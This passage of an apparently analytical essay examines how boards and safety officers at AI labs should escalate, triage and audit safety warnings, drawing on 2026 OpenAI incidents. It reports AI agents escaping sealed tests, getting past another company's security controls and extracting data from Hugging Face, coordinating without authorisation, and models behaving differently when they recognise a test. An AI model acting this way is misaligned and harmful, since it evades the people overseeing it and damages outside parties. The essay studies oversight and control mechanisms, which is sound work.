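Few other developers had put anything similar in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20 per cent, although a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 75. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. The median for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent.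 Companies often used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as large as pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision.

These grades are for documents, so a company may do more or less than it has written down. But an employee who wants to know whether a warning should go to the board can consult only the document.

### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour by a model. The most severe alerts page staff day and night. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

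Other changes were still plans in August. OpenAI promised a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity, and clearer rules on who may pause a run or approve its restart.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process the company added in September for telling the public about misbehaviour by its models. Any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI says it will publish within six business days if the facts are already clear, and within twelve if the case needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, will take longer.

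OpenAI had an obvious reason to set deadlines. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders knew about another case, the wiki incident, for weeks and hid it while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

| Rule | What people report | Who receives it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's internal channel | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Officers and directors | Up to a quarter |
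| California's incident rule | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| EU code | Serious incidents | EU officials | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm |
| OpenAI's severe alerts | Dangerous behaviour by a model | On-call staff | Goal of 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's disclosure process | Misbehaviour by a model | The public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

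Directors appear in only one row. They can read public announcements, and executives will probably brief them before making one. But if colleagues overrule an employee who wants to disclose an incident, the employee can appeal to senior leadership, who may have the most to lose from disclosure. A board could easily fix this by letting the employee appeal further, to its safety committee.

### Triggers written in advance

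A company can decide beforehand which events people must escalate. A trigger might read, "If an agent reaches the internet from a sealed test, stop the test and tell the head of safety." People on call then don't have to argue about whether the event is serious. This applies Wohlstetter's advice to make plans that work without certainty. It also gives investigators a standard that was set before the accident.

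However, triggers can go off too often. OpenAI's planned list includes attempts to get round a boundary. When the company reviewed the training of the model behind the July attack, it found that these attempts had become more common as training went on, so a trigger for every attempt might go off constantly. A trigger for successful attempts only, such as a connection that reached an outside address, would produce fewer false alarms but leave less time to respond.

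Triggers also tend to describe the last accident. OpenAI's other two examples are unauthorised coordination between agents and getting past another company's security controls, so the three together closely match what happened in July. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed yet.

It may help to base escalation triggers on the assumptions that make a test safe to run. Before each test, the team would list these few assumptions, such as "agents cannot reach one another", and then escalate any evidence against one of them, whatever its cause. NASA could have had such a trigger for hot gas touching an O-ring, and OpenAI could have had one for the June alert. These triggers would still miss assumptions that nobody thought to write down, so employees also need a way to escalate warnings that fit no trigger.

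### Tiers, and how many warnings a board can use

A board might sort warnings into three tiers by severity and keep the top one small:

| Tier | What belongs in it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that a barrier protecting outsiders has failed | Staff stop the activity, and the chair of the safety committee hears within a day |
| 2 | A specific warning that contradicts a listed assumption, or one that an executive has turned down | The committee gets the original text at its next meeting |
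| 3 | Everything else | The committee gets totals and the results of an audit |

The second tier uses the original text because summaries hide unusual reports. It also includes warnings that executives have turned down, so that the people who rejected a warning can't also decide whether the board hears of it. The employees' emails about monitoring would have reached the committee this way.

Staff could put a warning in the wrong tier. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using forbidden means to solve hard tasks. A company may well have separate scales for break-ins and misbehaving models. If a report could go on either, staff should use the one that gives it the higher tier.

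The number of warnings that reach the second tier should depend on how many the directors can discuss properly. If they meet four times a year and have time to discuss four warnings at each meeting, they can deal with 16 a year. At the hypothetical company with 1,000 warnings a year, 2 of them serious, two equally strict readers let through only about 4 a year but missed 19 per cent of the serious ones.

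The directors in this example have time for more than 4 warnings a year. If the second reader passed 99 per cent of the serious warnings and 27 per cent of the harmless ones, about 15 a year would reach the board, and the share of serious warnings stopped by one reader or the other would fall to 11 per cent. Both figures assume that the readers make independent mistakes. The second reader should therefore pass as many warnings as the board has time to consider, instead of trying to keep its agenda short. Directors would have to accept that only about one in nine of these warnings is serious.

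### Someone who can go round the executives

At Marshall, Reinartz decided not to tell the officials above him about the argument over the O-rings. A safety officer with direct access to directors could have told them anyway. The officer's independence would depend partly on whether the board's committee or the chief executive controls the officer's pay and dismissal. The officer should also meet the committee regularly without other executives present, so that asking for a meeting doesn't look like an accusation.

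Such an officer has drawbacks too. Engineers may send everything to the officer to protect themselves, and managers may share less with someone who can report them. The officer is also one more person who can lose a warning. The officer needs the right to put an unanswered warning back on the agenda until somebody decides what to do, because access alone is not enough. The auditors at Barings got their report about Leeson to the chief executive of the investment bank, and nobody acted on it.

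Internal audit's job is to check whether the sorting works. The officer shouldn't do this as well, because they would be grading their own decisions. Outsiders could do some of the checking. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four organisations, including METR, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. A board worried about lost warnings would want to know whether the assessors may look at closed alerts and talk to the people who closed them, which was outside METR's remit in August.

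### A reason for every closed warning

Walters left the water cooler at Babcock and Wilcox unsure which question Karrasch had answered. If Karrasch had needed to write down why he was closing the matter, he would have had to specify which question he was answering, and the engineers could have disputed his answer.

A useful entry would say what the person checked, why the danger seemed small, and what new fact would reopen the case. At the gas company, the manager might have written, "Probably the test bench again; reopen if the bench is sound." The engineer could have replied the same day that a contractor had repaired the bench. After OpenAI's June alert, an entry might have read, "The activity comes from our own test." A colleague might then have asked why a sealed test was reaching other parts of the network.

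At five minutes each, the hypothetical company's 948 closures would take 79 hours a year, which is manageable. Ten thousand automatic alerts would take more than 800 hours, so staff would have to close similar alerts in batches, with one reason per batch. Someone should check a few alerts in each batch, because an alert that differs from the rest is easy to miss.

Lawyers may object more strongly than engineers, because a dated entry makes it easier for shareholders to prove in a Delaware court that directors consciously ignored a red flag. A company could react by writing less or by filling the records with noncommittal phrases. But bare minutes did not protect Blue Bell's directors from a lawsuit. A short, honest entry also protects a manager who had a good reason, since it shows what the manager knew before the accident.

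### Pausing before the argument is over

The shuttle's managers made engineers prove the danger, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule would probably have changed the outcome of the June alert. The responders had confirmed what the agents were doing, so they could not have called the alarm false. They would have had to stop the test if the monitor had ranked the alert among the most severe.

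On 11 July the agents uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face and got internal configuration data out of its servers three minutes later, according to OpenAI's timeline. The rule's half-hour to notify people and further half-hour to check would have been far too slow to interrupt that step. The rule can work on signs that come days earlier, but a fast attack needs an automatic stop, with people checking afterwards. OpenAI says fully automatic shutdown for severe problems is its eventual goal.

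Whether automatic stops are worth their cost depends mainly on the number of false alarms. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost work, and an escape costs $50 million. With two false alarms a week, the pauses cost about $10 million a year and pay for themselves if they prevent one escape every five years. With twenty a week, they would have to prevent two escapes a year. Staff under that pressure would also be tempted to dismiss alarms after a quick look, so an auditor should recheck some of those decisions.

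A company loses less by pausing a run if the run is easy to resume, but restarting shouldn't be too easy. In July, OpenAI's agents were back online the morning after the tests restarted. Before a restart, someone who isn't responsible for meeting the release date could require an explanation of how the agents got out and why the repair would stop another attempt.

### Two ways to check the filter

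Serious warnings could still disappear even with all these rules on paper. An auditor could check for this by investigating 300 closed warnings chosen at random. If 1 per cent of all closed warnings were misses, a sample of this size would contain at least one about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the auditor finds none, they can therefore be fairly confident that the miss rate among closed warnings is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number checked gives a quick estimate of this limit.

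A limit of 1 per cent is far too coarse if only 0.2 per cent of all warnings are serious. Even the worst possible filter, one that closed every warning, would have a miss rate of only 0.2 per cent. The audit would give it a clean result 55 per cent of the time, because the sample of 300 would contain none of its misses.

To show that a filter loses no more than a tenth of the serious warnings, the auditor would have to lower the limit to about 0.02 per cent. That would mean reading about 15,000 closed warnings without finding a miss, and the hypothetical company would need almost 16 years to close that many.

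The auditor can find many more of the missed serious warnings by reading the closed warnings that came closest to being passed up. In the example, lowering the filter's threshold to pass 99 per cent of serious warnings instead of 90 would also let through another 224 harmless ones a year. An auditor who read the 224 or so closed warnings nearest the threshold would therefore see about nine-tenths of the serious warnings the filter had missed, compared with about a quarter in a random sample of the same size. The company would need to record how alarming each warning looked when it arrived. The auditor should still check some warnings at random, because this method would not find one like Dunn's, which customer service had filed as a question about downtime.

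The other test is to plant warnings. The auditor writes 30 realistic reports of serious dangers, slips them in among the real ones over a year and counts how many go up. If all 30 do, the same shortcut gives an upper limit of 3 in 30, so the filter probably loses less than about 10 per cent of warnings like these. If one is lost, the limit rises to about 15 per cent. This test needs far fewer warnings than the random sample because every planted warning is serious.

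Even five planted warnings would expose a bad filter. A filter that loses half of all serious warnings has only a 3 per cent chance of letting all five through.

The result applies only to warnings like the planted ones, and people tend to describe invented dangers too clearly. Old warnings with the names and details changed would be more realistic. OpenAI could use the late-May observation as the team first reported it, if anyone wrote it down. It could also mix in old alerts that came to nothing, so that staff can't pass the test by escalating everything. Somebody must also be ready to reveal the test before anyone stops an expensive run because of it.

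### The October 2026 dismissals

Planting a warning and reading closed warnings both show only what happens after somebody has spoken up. Neither method would find a warning that an employee was afraid to send.

This problem came up in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

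Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni made their case to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal until then, and that if people could suddenly be fired for normal conduct, everyone was "left guessing where the line is".

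Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a written rule while doing what they and their managers had long treated as part of the job. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns allows for this conflict because it forbids retaliation against people who raise safety concerns in good faith but also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The committee could apply Dekker's question about broken rules by asking how many other employees had shared similar material with METR, and what happened to them. If several had done so without trouble, the rule was not as clear as OpenAI says, but OpenAI has a much better case if these three shared something that nobody else would have.

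Colleagues may stop reporting concerns whichever account is true, because they act on what they believe happened. OpenAI could reduce their fear of speaking up by giving staff examples of what they may and may not share with outside evaluators. The board could also require one of its committees to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. This would delay some justified dismissals, including those of people who had leaked secrets, and a few employees might raise a concern just to protect their jobs.

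The law gives limited reassurance. Senate Bill 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR. LawAI puts the maximum state fine for retaliation at $10,000, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although an employee who sued could also win damages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until there was independent oversight.

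Boards will find fear among staff hard to measure. A fall in reports could mean that staff are frightened or that the models are behaving better. A rise in the share of anonymous reports would be more informative, as would an anonymous survey on whether staff had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past three months.

### A warning whose outcome nobody knows

In late November 2026 Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) summarises the report, which drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions. Some experts thought people could keep control of far more capable systems, while others wanted to pause training new models. Staff also accused managers of putting the race with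 competitors first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the company would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control.

Most of this is too general for a director to act on, but one part is specific. Researchers said that models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so a model could look safe in a test and act unsafely in ordinary use. This contradicts an assumption behind every decision that relies on such tests. It also suggests a fairly easy check, comparing what the tests predicted with what monitors find in a model's everyday work inside the company.

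The directors should also find out whether the people who spoke to Axios had used the company's own channels first. If so, the directors can ask to see the reports and the replies. If not, staff may not trust those channels.

The directors could then record their judgement while nobody knows how things will turn out. An invented entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry, December 2026 |
|---|---|
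| Warning | Staff say that safety tests may not show how our internal models really behave |
| Assumption at stake | A model that passes our tests will behave as well in ordinary use |
| Event to forecast | By 30 June 2027, an internal model acting without permission does more than $10 million of damage outside the company |
| Four directors' estimates, written separately | 5%, 10%, 10% and 30% |
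| Check | Compare monitoring of everyday use with test results by 31 January |
| Decision | Limit the newest model to closely monitored work until then; no general pause |
| What would change it | A confirmed case of dangerous behaviour that the tests should have caught |

The directors' estimates vary widely, but the decision may not depend on whose is right. Suppose the limit on the newest model costs 1 unit, the damage would cost 50, and the limit would prevent it half the time. The limit is then worthwhile if the chance of damage is above 4 per cent, and every director's estimate was higher than that. A general pause might cost 10 units and prevent the damage completely, so it would be worthwhile if the chance were above 20 per cent, and only one director's estimate was that high.

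If a model causes serious damage in the spring, the directors will probably remember being more worried than they were, or insist that nobody could have known. Investigators could check both claims against the entry. If June passes without serious damage, the worried staff may still have been right, because something with a 10 per cent chance of happening fails to happen nine times in ten. The comparison due in January would be better evidence, since it could show that the tests were misleading even if no accident had happened.
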